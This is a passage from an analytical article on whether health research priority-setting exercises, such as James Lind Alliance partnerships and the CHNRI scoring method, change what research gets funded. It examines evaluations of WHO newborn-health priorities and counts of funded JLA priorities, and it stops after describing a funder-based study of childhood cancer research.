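# Do health research priority-setting exercises change what gets funded?

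## What priority-setting exercises produce and how influence can be measured

A health research priority-setting exercise is a structured process in which a group produces a ranked list of research questions. The group may include patients, clinicians, researchers, officials or a mixture, and the list may cover anything from the work of one hospital to child deaths worldwide. Organisers usually publish the list in a journal or report and hope that others will act on it. Many organisers control no research money, so their list can change what gets studied only by changing other people's decisions.

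The case for such exercises starts from scarcity. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024) point out in *Ethics and health research priority setting* that there are always more worthwhile projects than resources to support them, so somebody sets priorities even if they don't call it that. A funder who claims only to back the best science still decides which patients stand to benefit. Formal exercises make that choice visible. Much of the modern interest in them goes back to a 1990 report by the Commission on Health Research for Development, an international body. The report found that most illness fell on poor countries, while most research investment went to the health problems of rich ones.

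*Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* (Yoshida, 2016) gives the best picture of how common the exercises became. Yoshida searched PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers, for exercises published from 2001 to 2014. Of the 343 publications found, 165 remained after Yoshida removed irrelevant papers and reviews that set no priorities of their own. That is about 12 a year, but the pace was rising, and 34 appeared in 2014. Half of the exercises concerned high-income countries, 28% low- and middle-income countries and 21% the whole world. Of the 97 that Yoshida could assign to a single country, 26 were from the UK.

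The two most common methods were CHNRI and Delphi. About 26% of the exercises used CHNRI, in which experts propose research questions and score them against set criteria, and 24% used Delphi, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The James Lind Alliance method, which puts patients and clinicians in charge, accounted for 8%. A further 19% relied on expert panels and focus groups and gave few details, and about 3% described no clear process. These figures exclude the many reports that were never published in a journal. An earlier review of exercises run from the headquarters of the World Health Organization (WHO) found 230 documents, a good part of them unpublished.

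The James Lind Alliance has now supported more than 200 exercises, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (2026) reports over 200 published studies using the CHNRI method. Follow-up has been much less common. Yoshida cites a review by McGregor and colleagues of 91 exercises in low- and middle-income countries, which found that many had no strategy for turning the results into research projects and would often remain "one-time exercises".

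### The James Lind Alliance method

The James Lind Alliance (JLA) is a UK non-profit initiative founded in 2004, partly in response to studies that had found a mismatch between the research being done and the evidence that patients and clinicians wanted. Each exercise that uses its method is called a Priority Setting Partnership (PSP). A PSP covers one condition or service and usually ends with a published list of ten questions, the Top 10. The first PSP, on asthma, finished in 2007. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a large UK public funder, pays for the JLA's small central team but does not normally pay for the partnerships, which raise their own money from charities, research networks and universities.

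Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, describe the process in eight steps. First, patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with a JLA adviser. The group then runs an open survey asking people with experience of the condition what they would like research to answer. The replies come as complaints, anecdotes and partly formed questions, so the third step is to sort them, discard those outside the scope and merge the rest into a list of about 40 to 70 questions. The team checks these against existing evidence, drops any already answered, and uses a second survey to cut the list to between 20 and 30.

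The fifth step is a workshop of roughly 12 to 30 people. Under the procedure in the James Lind Alliance's *Guidebook* (2021), participants discuss and rank the questions in small groups, review the combined ranking together, rank the questions again in small groups, and finally agree on the Top 10 together. The partnership then publishes both the Top 10 and the longer shortlist. In the seventh step it works with funders and researchers to influence their decisions, and in the eighth it monitors what happens to the priorities.

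In *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, Jessa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 partnerships on child and adolescent health. The median number of participants was 312 in the first survey, 253 in the second and 22 in the workshop. So a few hundred people decide which questions reach the shortlist, and about two dozen choose the top ten. Workshop participants reach agreement through discussion, without scoring criteria, so the ranking doesn't measure how much more important the third priority is than the eighth.

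The JLA also excludes drug companies and other businesses, as well as researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers. This rule protects the list from people who want work for their own laboratories. It also means that many of the people who would have to write the grant proposals did not help to write the list and may never have heard of it.

That makes the method depend heavily on its last two steps, which are its weakest. Staley and colleagues describe the first six as well established and highly structured, and the last two as recent additions that are less well developed. The partnerships' practice fits that description. Of the 42 partnerships that Jessa and colleagues reviewed, 26 mentioned plans to share their findings, but only four indicated how or when they would evaluate what followed publication. The JLA says tracking is hard because years can pass between a priority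 list and a funded study, and any researcher in the world may take up a priority without telling the partnership.

### The CHNRI method

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative developed the CHNRI method with World Bank money and presented it in 2006. The original guidelines, *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (2008), list international agencies, large research donors and national governments as its intended users. Unlike the JLA method, CHNRI relies mostly on researchers and programme experts to do the ranking, and they work separately, each filling in a score sheet.

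A small management team first sets the context: the health problem, the population that should benefit, the time allowed for results, the acceptable level of risk, and the kind of return that investors want. These choices affect which research is favoured. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 applications of the method and found that 37 used a ten-year horizon. They argue that with a horizon that short, experts tend to favour research on delivering existing treatments over research to find new ones.

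Next the team asks a large number of experts for their best research ideas and merges the duplicates, which usually leaves no more than 200. The experts then judge every idea on five standard criteria:

- whether a study could answer the question
- whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention
- whether health services could deliver and afford that intervention
- how far it could reduce the burden of disease
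- whether it would make health more equal

Organisers may change the criteria, and in about two-thirds of the first 50 exercises they did.

A scorer answers yes (1 point), no (0) or an informed maybe (0.5), and leaves a blank where he or she does not know enough to judge. The score on one criterion is the sum of the points divided by the number of scorers, as a percentage. The research priority score is the plain average of the five criterion scores. Suppose that four experts assess one question and answer as follows (the answers are invented):

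| Criterion | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Criterion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 ÷ 4 = 87.5% |
| Effectiveness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Deliverability | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% |
| Burden reduction | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Equity | 1 | 1 | blank | 1 | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |

The five criterion scores add up to 375, so the research priority score is 375 ÷ 5 = 75%. One equity answer was left blank, so the table divides the equity points by the three answers received, following one published version of the rule. Another version divides by all four scorers, which lowers the equity score to 75% and the overall score to 70%. Funders or members of the public can also give some criteria more weight. If they counted equity twice, the score in the table would become 475 ÷ 6, or about 79%.

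In a WHO exercise reported in *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, Yoshida, Martines and colleagues (2016) invited 200 of the most productive researchers in the field and 400 programme experts to propose research questions. Of these, 132 submitted 396 questions, which the organisers reduced to 205, and 91 people scored them. The scores ranged from 47% to 90%. The top-scoring question was whether trained health workers using a simplified resuscitation programme could reduce deaths from lack of oxygen at birth, and nine of the top ten were about delivering known interventions. The organisers undertook to track research funding, calls for proposals and trial registers afterwards, which few exercises do.

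Advocates of the CHNRI method aptly describe its scores as a measure of "collective optimism". A score of 90% shows that experts think well of a question but doesn't predict whether anyone will fund it. None of the standard criteria concerns funders, and only two of the first 50 exercises added a criterion for how fundable an idea was. Rudan, who led the method's development, recalls in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (2025) that participants at a 2009 WHO meeting with funders concluded that tracking the method's influence on funders' decisions would be even harder than getting them involved.

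The choice of scorers also makes influence hard to measure. Yoshida lists the effect of research already in progress on the scores as one of the method's disadvantages. The experts who nominate and rank the questions are often the people who will apply for the next round of grants. If they nominate what they already plan to study, the listed questions will be researched after the exercise, but they would have been researched without it.

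### From a listed topic to a funded study

A priority must go through several steps before it becomes a study, and it can stall at any of them. Most JLA priorities start out broad, because the Top 10 is meant to identify important areas and need not contain finished research questions. One priority in the set that Jessa and colleagues collected is to find out which management strategy for acne gives the best short- and long-term outcomes. No trial can test that as it stands. Someone has to establish which parts of the topic remain open, turn one of them into a focused question and design a project to answer it. For a trial, the focused question normally names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. An example is whether teenagers with moderate acne who take a certain tablet have fewer relapses within a year than those who use a certain cream. Another team could start from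 the same priority and design a trial of diet.

The question then needs a willing funder, and funders choose what to fund in two main ways. Under responsive funding, researchers propose their own topics and the funder picks among the proposals, so a priority list can matter only if applicants or reviewers pay attention to it. Under commissioned research, the funder names the question and invites teams to compete for the work. This model was unusual when the Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, now part of NIHR, adopted it in 1993 (Young, Milne and colleagues, 2011, *Research to meet the needs of the NHS*). Experts and members of the public suggest topics, the programme ranks them and writes briefs for the chosen ones, and research teams must keep closely to the brief (Hammond, McAuley and colleagues, *Commissioned vs. researcher-led research*).

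Commissioning research is the most direct way for a priority list to influence funding, but it accounts for only part of the money. In *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research*, Hammond and Hay (2025) examined randomised trials from NIHR programmes that fund both commissioned and researcher-led work, and found that 52 of the 82 trials came from researchers' own proposals. In October 2025, for example, Health and Care Research Wales' *Programme Grants for Applied Research* notice listed a researcher-led call alongside a commissioned call reserved for JLA priorities.

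Even a sympathetic funder will turn down many priorities. A national HTA trial typically costs over £1 million, so the programme wants some assurance that the treatment may work, that somebody has already tried it in an ordinary health or care setting, and that the NHS would use it if it proved effective. The JLA's *Guidebook* lists the programme's most common obstacles: the question is too broad or too specific, nobody can say what standard care is, or another study already addresses the question. A priority may therefore receive no grant because the research is already under way, in which case the list has changed nothing even though the question is being answered.

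Once a funder issues a call, research teams have to apply. Some fields have few researchers with the skills or the wish to take up what patients ask for, so a call can draw hardly any usable proposals. If a good team applies and wins, the grant appears in the funder's records. If the study is a trial, researchers then record its design and planned outcomes in a public registry. Publication comes last, often years later. Three years after a list appears, an evaluator who looks for papers will therefore find much less than one who looks for grants.

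### Uptake, alignment and attributable effect

People who ask whether an exercise "worked" may be asking about any of three quantities, which can differ widely for the same list. Uptake is research on a listed priority that was funded, registered or published after the list appeared. Alignment is how closely the mix of research under way matches the stated priorities, whatever the cause. The attributable effect is the part of uptake that would not have happened without the exercise.

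In a hypothetical example, an exercise lists 20 priorities, and researchers study 15 of them over the next several years, with one study each. Twelve of those studies would have gone ahead anyway, because a team had already planned them or a funder already cared about the subject. Uptake is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but the attributable effect is only 15 − 12 = 3 studies. If the field started 150 studies in the same years, the share that addressed a listed priority is 15 in 150, or 10%. Without the exercise it would have been 8%, assuming the three extra studies replaced others. A charity that saw only the 75% might well pay for another exercise, even though 12 of the 15 studies would have happened without the first.

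Nobody can observe that 12 of the 15 studies would have happened without the list, because grants and papers record only the research that did happen. The list's effect could be anywhere from zero studies, if all 15 would have happened anyway, to 15, if none would have. An evaluator has to estimate the missing number from other evidence, such as the earlier trend in funding or what happened to similar questions that missed the list.

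Many of the studies that match a listed priority would probably have been funded without the exercise, because exercises tend to pick questions that many people already consider important. Broad wording adds to these matches, since almost any new acne trial could count as answering a question about how best to manage acne. Some research charities ask applicants to tick a box if their proposal addresses a priority. A ticked box shows that the applicant knew of the list, but not that the list changed the proposal.

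A simple count of studies can also understate a priority list's influence. It misses cases where the list brought a study forward by some years or changed the outcomes it measured, as well as projects that nobody reported back. Counting money instead of studies does not solve these problems because, as Staley and colleagues note, a modest study can settle some topics while others need an expensive trial. Jessa and colleagues found that large health research funders in the UK, Canada and the US do not appear to report what share of their research addresses priorities set by patients.

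### What each kind of study could show

Evaluators have tried to measure influence in several ways. Searching the literature for later work on each listed question can measure uptake but cannot show which studies the list prompted. Matching a Top 10 against funders' award records measures uptake sooner, since grants come before papers. Comparing registered trials with stated priorities measures alignment at one moment. Portfolio analysis, which sorts a funder's grants by topic to see what share of the money each topic receives, can show whether alignment rose after an exercise, although an election or a scientific advance may have moved the money in the same years. Interviews with funders and researchers can show how a list was used in a particular decision, as far as people remember it and are candid about it. Where a funder has issued a call or set money aside for listed priorities, its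 records link each grant to a priority but do not show whether the same teams would have found support elsewhere.

An evaluator needs a comparison group to estimate how much an exercise changed funding. The JLA publishes its shortlist, which provides a rough one, because the questions that just missed the Top 10 went through the same surveys and workshop as those that just made it. If funders later took up both groups at the same rate, a place in the Top 10 probably made little difference, though the exercise as a whole might still have drawn attention to every question on the shortlist. A randomised test would be stronger. Organisers could draw lots to decide which priorities receive follow-through (work after publication to turn them into funded studies) and compare how many in each group won grants. Ten questions are too few for such a test, so several partnerships would have to pool their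 lists.

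## Searches for later research on the World Health Organization's newborn priorities

The simplest way to look for an exercise's influence is to search some years later for studies on each listed question. Among exercises that used the CHNRI method, the most thorough search covers the newborn health priorities that WHO published in May 2014. These came from the exercise described earlier, in which 91 experts scored 205 questions.

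The 20 questions on the published list are not the 20 with the highest scores, because Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues (2014), in *Newborn health research priorities beyond 2015*, ranked each type of research separately. Delivery research studies how to bring known treatments to more mothers and babies, development research aims to improve existing treatments, and discovery research looks for new ones. The list takes the top ten delivery questions and the top five of each other type. In the full results, which Yoshida, Martines and colleagues published two years later, the five listed discovery questions ranked between 55th and 116th, so a single ranking would have left discovery research off the list. Roughly 95 questions missed the list despite ranking above the lowest question on it.

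### What the 2022 review found

Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, looked for completed and ongoing research on all 20 questions. They searched MEDLINE and Web of Science (two large databases of scientific papers), Cochrane CENTRAL (a collection of trial reports), trial registries and funders' websites, covering July 2014 to May 2022. They counted a study only if its design was adequate for the question. They then rated the uptake of each priority against criteria they had set in advance.

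Eight priorities (40%) had high uptake, eleven (55%) had moderate uptake, and one remained unaddressed. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the field had done adequate research on pressing problems in newborn health, and asked funders and researchers to turn to less-studied areas.

They name the twelve questions that fell short of a high rating, so the other eight on the 2014 list must have reached it. Sorted by type of research, the ratings look like this:

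| Type of research | Questions listed | Priority scores | High uptake | Moderate uptake | Unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 79–90% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Development | 5 | 74–82% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Discovery | 5 | 61–71% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

No discovery question had high uptake, perhaps because new drugs and diagnostic methods take many years to develop and the exercise covered the period up to 2025. The delivery questions are better evidence of whether rank mattered. The four with moderate uptake had an average score of 85%, while the six with high uptake averaged 82%, and the top-scoring question of all had only moderate uptake. If funders had followed the ranking, the higher-ranked questions should have had more uptake. Ten questions with such similar scores can't rule out an effect, but they give no sign that a higher rank brought more research.

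### Three of the priorities

The question that nobody took up was whether community health workers could reduce deaths by treating newborn sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with oral antibiotics at home when the family cannot get to a hospital. It ranked 38th of the 205. Researchers did study related questions. One on the list, about giving injectable antibiotics at home and in local clinics, is among the eight with high uptake. WHO also coordinated research in two countries on treating serious infections outside hospital, according to Yoshida (2019), *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities*, a doctoral thesis by the WHO staff member who coordinated the newborn exercise. Gupta and colleagues seem to have read the question strictly and not counted this related research. That makes their other ratings more credible, because a looser reading could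 have matched some research to almost any question on the list.

The top-ranked priority, on simplified resuscitation for babies who lack oxygen at birth, had moderate uptake. The scorers saw few practical obstacles to it, giving it 96% for answerability and 94% for deliverability. The second-ranked priority, on how to spread health workers' skills in preventing and managing the same problem, had high uptake. A study of a training programme might be relevant to both questions, and whoever counts the studies must decide where to put it, so a difference of one grade between such closely related questions may mean little.

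Two questions on the list concern kangaroo mother care, in which the mother holds a small baby skin to skin against her chest. The question of how hospitals and clinics could offer it more widely had high uptake. The question of whether starting it in the community reduces deaths among otherwise stable small babies had moderate uptake. There is some record of how research on kangaroo mother care came to be funded.

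### Grants that came through WHO

Yoshida reports that by 2019 major funders had supported studies of six priorities from the newborn exercise through a grant to WHO. The six studies received more than $20 million and involved 18 research institutions and universities in ten countries. Three of the studies concerned kangaroo mother care. One tested starting it in the community in India, and another worked on expanding it in health facilities in India and Ethiopia. The third compared starting it immediately after birth with the usual intermittent care, for babies of 1.0 to 1.8 kg in four African countries and India.

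After the list appeared, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, a large private funder of global health research, held two meetings on research priorities for kangaroo mother care. WHO then ran a workshop where researchers wrote proposals, and it invited donors to attend. This sequence is the best evidence that the newborn list caused any research because, unlike a count of later papers, it includes named priorities, a named funder and events that connect them.

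But the foundation had also helped pay for the exercise, and Yoshida describes it as a supporter of kangaroo mother care and of treatment by community health workers. Two donors sat on the team that managed the exercise. The WHO department that set the priorities also raised the money and coordinated the studies. With those contacts, it might well have raised money for kangaroo care trials without the list. Some of the studies also match the priorities only loosely. The five-country trial tested starting kangaroo care immediately after birth, but neither of the two kangaroo care questions on the list is about that.

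Yoshida says that it would have helped to document how the priorities became funded proposals. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the ranking changed donors' minds or gave them a respectable reason to fund what they already wanted to fund. Even in the second case, the ranking could matter, because a programme officer with a WHO list in hand may get board approval sooner. Starting a study two years earlier would be a real effect, though a smaller one than $20 million of new research.

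Yoshida also worked on a midwifery exercise, which allows a rough comparison. It used a modified CHNRI method and collected opinions from 270 participants, far more than the newborn exercise. It led to a research alliance and several international meetings that brought together donors and others, but by 2019 none of its priorities had received funding. Yoshida attributes the newborn exercise's success partly to a core team member with good connections to donors. That explanation fits both cases, though two exercises on different subjects can't establish it. The midwifery list was also about two years newer, and its scores were clustered so closely around 85% that they gave funders little help in choosing among the questions.

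### Research that was already under way

The 2022 review covered papers from July 2014 onward, two months after the list appeared, so it has no baseline for judging whether research on the 20 questions grew, shrank or stayed the same. A question that scientists had already studied heavily for a decade could get a high rating if they kept studying it. Many of the papers from the first years of the search must also report studies that began before the list existed.

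Several of the topics had been on WHO's agenda for some time. In 2007 and 2008 the organisation ran a series of CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child death. In one of them, reported in *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* (Bahl, Martines and colleagues, 2012), 21 researchers proposed 82 ideas. The top ten included identifying, within a day or two of birth, underweight babies born at home so that they could receive extra care. The 2014 list includes the question of whether extra care from community health workers can reduce deaths among such babies.

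The top five priorities in the earlier exercise on newborn infections included promoting exclusive breastfeeding and putting disinfectant on the umbilical cord, and both appeared again in 2014. So did two from the earlier exercise on deaths during birth: training community workers to spot danger signs in pregnant women, and perinatal audits, in which staff review deaths and other bad outcomes around birth to improve care. This brings the number of repeated topics to at least five of the 20. On one of them, cord disinfectants, Yoshida found six papers published from 2010 to 2014.

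The earlier lists may have started this research, in which case the whole series deserves the credit. Testing that would require a separate baseline for the earlier exercises, since experts had presumably proposed those topics because people in the field already cared about them.

The review also lacks a comparison group, because Gupta and colleagues did not search for research on the 185 questions that WHO's experts scored but that did not make the list. Uptake of 19 out of 20 priorities is evidence of the list's influence only if the other questions did worse. If 95% of them also had at least moderate uptake over the same eight years, the list made no visible difference. Even if the figure was 60%, the gap of 35 percentage points would reflect the scorers' foresight as well as the list's influence, because they had favoured questions that looked answerable and likely to lead to usable treatments,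 and such questions attract researchers anyway. Comparing questions just above and just below the cut-off would reduce this problem.

The review's four authors did the rating, and two of them, Sachiyo Yoshida and Rajiv Bahl, had been first and last author on the 2014 list. The review came from the WHO department that had run the exercise and had coordinated some of the research the review was looking for. Setting the criteria beforehand limited the authors' discretion, and they would probably not have rated most of the list as moderate if they had wanted to flatter it. Even so, "high" and "moderate" are judgements, and a second team with no stake in the list could have made them independently.

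### Papers, authors and citations after four earlier exercises

One chapter of Yoshida's thesis reports a PubMed search for papers on the top five priorities from each of four exercises in the 2007–2008 series. The exercises were on diarrhoea, pneumonia, newborn infections and deaths related to events during birth. The search covered roughly the five years after each list appeared and found 131 papers: 54 on the pneumonia priorities, 33 on diarrhoea, 25 on deaths during birth and 19 on newborn infections.

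The number of papers varied widely between questions. More than half of the pneumonia papers (28 of 54) addressed one question, about which risk factors lead to severe pneumonia and which children need hospital admission. The top newborn infection priority, on promoting breastfeeding, hygienic cord care and prompt treatment at home, had one paper, while the question on cord disinfectants just below it had six. As with the 2014 list, a higher rank did not reliably bring more research. Convenience may explain some of the pattern, since researchers can often study risk factors with existing hospital records but need a field programme to change what families do at home. Yoshida warns against reading too much into such counts, because one large, well-designed study may settle a question that ten small ones leave open.

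Yoshida's thesis also describes a rarer and more useful follow-up, a survey of researchers who had published on a listed priority without mentioning the exercise. It asked whether they knew of the exercise and, if so, whether it had influenced their proposal or their plans for one. About a quarter of respondents had heard of it; about 16% said it had influenced them and 9% said it had not. So roughly three-quarters of respondents had done research that a literature search would count as uptake without knowing the list existed.

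This survey is the most direct evidence from any of the CHNRI exercises on the gap between uptake and the attributable effect, and it suggests that the gap is large. It is still one small survey, and only 48% of the authors replied. Those who recognised the exercise may have been more likely to answer, which would make the true share smaller. But Yoshida did not survey the authors who had cited the exercise, and some of them may have chosen their topic because of it. Authors may also not know a funder's reasons. If a foundation read the pneumonia list and then invited proposals on risk factors, the winning team might never have learned where the idea came from.

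Citation counts are less informative. By June 2018, 248 articles had cited the five WHO exercises in the series, and 188 remained after Yoshida removed those from institutions affiliated with the CHNRI method. The University of Edinburgh, where the method's lead developer works, produced the most citing articles, followed by WHO and University College London. Institutions in Pakistan, Bangladesh and India accounted for 18% of the citing articles, a modest share given that the priority lists concerned child deaths in poor countries.

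Yoshida also recorded who funded the citing research. Among the ten most frequently mentioned funders, the Gates Foundation accounted for 29% of mentions, WHO for 17% and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, for 11%. One would expect these organisations to fund research on child health in poor countries with or without a list of priorities. Researchers may also cite a WHO priority to show the importance of a subject they chose years earlier. The figures don't include amounts of money or an earlier period for comparison, so they cannot show whether any of these funders changed what it supported.

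### When the scorers are the people who do the research

The worry that experts nominate and favour what they already plan to study applies with some force to the newborn exercise, because so few of the people invited took part. WHO approached nearly 600 experts and 91 returned scores. The response varied a good deal from group to group:

| Group invited | Approached | Returned scores | Response |
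|---|---|---|---|
| Most-published newborn researchers worldwide | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| Most-published newborn researchers in low- and middle-income countries | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Most-published stillbirth researchers | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Programme experts | 378 | 38 | 10% |

The organisers had invited almost twice as many programme experts as researchers, but researchers did most of the scoring. Nearly half of the programme experts who returned scores also described themselves as researchers. Only four stillbirth specialists took part, and the question about what causes stillbirth before labour had the lowest score of the 20. It is not known whether the small number of specialists affected that score.

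With 91 scorers, a single expert could do little to promote a favourite project, since one person could move a question's overall score by only about one percentage point. Ten people who work on the same treatment could move it by 11 points, the gap between first and tenth place among the delivery questions.

The standard criteria also favor research that was likely to happen soon, even if no scorer has a stake in it. Scorers judge answerability by how much research capacity a study would need and how far current knowledge is from the answer. This is a sensible criterion, but it gives high scores to questions for which capable teams exist and much of the groundwork is finished.

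Yoshida concluded that the low response left "substantial potential for self-selection bias". To see whether the bias had affected the results, the thesis compares researchers' scores with programme managers' scores, finds the totals similar and infers that self-selection did not matter. This does not follow, because both groups consisted of people who had chosen to reply, and comparing them cannot show how the roughly 500 who had not replied would have scored. Nor does it show whether anyone favoured their own work. To test that, the organisers would have to ask all the scorers what they were currently studying, then compare their scores for those questions with everyone else's.

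Participants publishing on their own favourite questions produced less than a tenth of the apparent uptake of the four earlier lists. According to the thesis, 11 of the 131 papers on those lists had a co-author who had taken part in one of the exercises, and there were only seven such co-authors. However, those exercises were small, with between 13 and 45 scorers each, and the count misses papers by the participants' students and colleagues. The newborn exercise had 91 scorers, many of them among the most prolific authors in the field, and no one has made the same count for its list.

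### The evaluations that are missing

In 2016 Yoshida, Martines and colleagues wrote that a five-year evaluation of the 2007–2008 exercises was under way and was already showing "an increased focus on identified research priorities" among donors, policymakers and researchers. They do not seem to have published the evaluation. In 2019 Yoshida, the lead author, wrote of being unable to find any reports on whether priorities received funding after an exercise. The evaluation may have become the thesis chapter, which covers papers and citations for most of the series but has no figures on what donors spent before and after the lists. Those figures would be needed to support the claim that donors increased their focus on the priorities.

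In 2025, Rudan, who coordinated the 2007–2008 exercises as a consultant to WHO, wrote that showing the method's value requires comparing its impact with what would have happened without it. Rudan calls the work of Gupta and colleagues a rare attempt at such an evaluation and discusses it as the first. Rudan's standard is the right one, but a search for later studies does not provide that comparison. Rudan also writes that the five WHO papers "directed global funding for priority research". WHO did present the priorities to funders at a meeting in 2009, but the article gives no funding data to support the claim.

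Rudan's history of the method, which runs to late 2025, describes no other evaluation of what happened to a priority list. It does mention a 2021 report from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office on exercises that had produced 30 priorities for Jordan and 50 for Pakistan. The office proposed to judge the exercises' success partly by changes in research funding compared with a baseline. Rudan gives no results from either country.

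## Counts of James Lind Alliance priorities that were funded

The evaluations of CHNRI exercises each follow one list or a handful. Madeline Tatum's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, covers several dozen JLA lists. Tatum examined 525 questions from published Top 10s and found that 17% had led to funded research and 45% to what Tatum calls translational work.

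The figure for translational work includes the questions that led to funded research. A question counted as having led to funded research if a funded study on it was under way or complete. Translational work also includes outcomes short of a funded study, such as a funded doctorate or a funder's commissioning brief. Tatum defined this category broadly to capture every recorded outcome. So 28% of the questions had prompted some activity but no funded study, and 55% had no recorded outcome.

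A brief doesn't always produce a study. *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019), a long report on the interviews that Staley and colleagues later published as an article, describes a funder whose call on one JLA priority was so badly worded that nobody could write a proposal for it. Tatum's wider class could include that call, although no research came of it. The narrower class leaves out doctorates, which are funded research, so its 17% is a little low, but it is still the better measure of uptake.

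Tatum also reports that lists averaged 1.67 questions with funded research and 4.33 with translational work. If every list had contributed exactly ten questions, 17% and 45% would give averages of 1.7 and 4.5. The percentages are per question and the averages are per list, so they can differ in this way when lists contribute unequal numbers. All four figures would fit 54 lists averaging 9.7 questions each, with 90 questions leading to funded research and 234 to translational work. JLA lists seldom have fewer than ten questions, so Tatum may have left a few questions out. This small discrepancy matters less than how the funded questions were spread across lists, which the average doesn't show. Nearly every list could have had one or two funded questions, or a few lists could have had many and a large number none.

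### Who recorded the outcomes

In the public summary of the dissertation, Tatum does not state who recorded the outcomes, when, or how the analysis treated questions with no recorded outcome. Two other reports help narrow the possible answers.

Tatum used classifications from an Oxford project led by Joanna Crocker. In *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023) classified 636 priorities that 63 partnerships had published from 2016 to 2020. They thank Tatum, then a master's student, for help, and the 525 questions almost certainly come from that set. If Tatum collected the outcomes around 2022, the oldest lists had been out for about six years and the newest for less than two. The 17% therefore covers both questions that had had enough time to be funded and questions that had not. Counting the same questions again today would probably give a higher figure.

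The outcomes probably came from the JLA's website. The JLA asks people to report funded studies on its priorities, but Staley and Crowe found no agreement about whose job this was. The researchers they interviewed assumed that the charities funding their work would report them. A charity can track its own awards through its application forms, but tracking other funders' awards is laborious. One university gave the task to a communications officer, who spent much of the time searching Google. Crocker and colleagues checked the information available on or through the JLA's website for 101 completed partnerships and found evidence of funded research for no more than half.

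A missing record can mean that nobody funded the question or that nobody reported the grant. Suppose half of Tatum's questions came from lists with no records, and Tatum counted all of them as unfunded. The true share funded could then be anywhere from 17%, if none of those questions were funded, to 67%, if all of them were. If Tatum instead excluded lists without records, the reported share would be too high, because partnerships with successes to report have more reason to keep records. Tatum gives the percentages for Top 10 priorities in general and mentions no such exclusion, so it seems more likely that Tatum counted questions without records as unfunded and that the reported share is too low.

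Other errors inflate the figure. The people who report grants usually want the partnership to have succeeded, and if a priority is broad, they can credit the partnership with a study that researchers had already been planning for years.

### What individual partnerships recorded

The organisers of the Tinnitus PSP sorted 2,483 submitted questions and held their final workshop in July 2012. Five years later the partnership produced a report on the work that had addressed its Top 10, which few other partnerships have done. In a December 2020 presentation on hearing research, the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre in London (2020) listed the partnership's progress as guidelines on tinnitus in children, trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, trials of hearing aids, a doctoral training programme and systematic reviews.

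That is a lot of activity for a neglected condition, but the list includes a guideline, which is not a study, and a training programme, which doesn't answer any particular question. It also gives no start dates, so new projects can't be separated from old ones. According to the James Lind Alliance report on the exercise, the director of a hearing research unit in Nottingham, who also headed its tinnitus research group, took a leading role in the partnership. A group like that would have kept studying tinnitus whatever the workshop decided. The priorities may well have changed which tinnitus studies it chose, but checking this would require its earlier plans.

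The Mild to Moderate Hearing Loss PSP published its Top 10 in 2015. Staley and Crowe report that by 2019 it could point to several projects: reports by NIHR and the Department of Health and Social Care, a doctoral studentship, an NIHR fellowship, systematic reviews and a feasibility study, which tests whether a full trial would be practical. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre credits the partnership with an NIHR fellowship awarded to Helen Henshaw for work on a behavioural programme to help adults get more benefit from hearing technology.

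Small and preparatory projects are about what one would expect four years after a list appears. They also show how much a count depends on its definitions, since two careful people could report different rates from the same record. The feasibility study would probably count as funded research under Tatum's rules, while the studentship would count only as translational work. A systematic review might count as either, depending on whether somebody had paid for it separately.

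The JLA collects success stories in the "Making a Difference" section of its website. One example, repeated on a web page titled *Research Priorities*, is that the Dementia PSP led an NIHR programme to fund two studies, including one on acute care for people with dementia. Such stories can show that some priorities get funded, but not how often, because nobody writes up the priorities that were not funded.

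The Asthma PSP provides the strongest claim that a list caused a study. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) reports that the partnership led to funding for a randomised trial of breathing exercises. It quotes Stephen Holgate, chair of the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, who said that without the partnership the subject "would never have been identified" as one with so much enthusiastic support. Holgate was talking about enthusiasm, not the grant, and several of the article's authors had helped to create or run the JLA. The claim is still plausible, because no manufacturer profits from breathing exercises, so no company had an obvious reason to pay for a trial, and researchers who had never asked patients could easily have missed how much they cared about the subject. Unlike the tinnitus and hearing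 records, this one includes a reason to think that the research would not have happened anyway, though it concerns only one trial on one priority.

### A count that started with the funders

A more reliable method is to ask funders what they funded. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, did this for the Children's Cancer PSP, whose final workshop discussed 23 questions and chose a Top 10. They contacted 63 possible funders and searched the public databases of three more. Thirty funders supplied or published usable data on 452 studies, worth almost £113 million, funded between January 2020 and July 2025. One researcher matched each study's aims to the 23 questions. A second did the same for a random fifth of the studies and agreed in 88% of cases.

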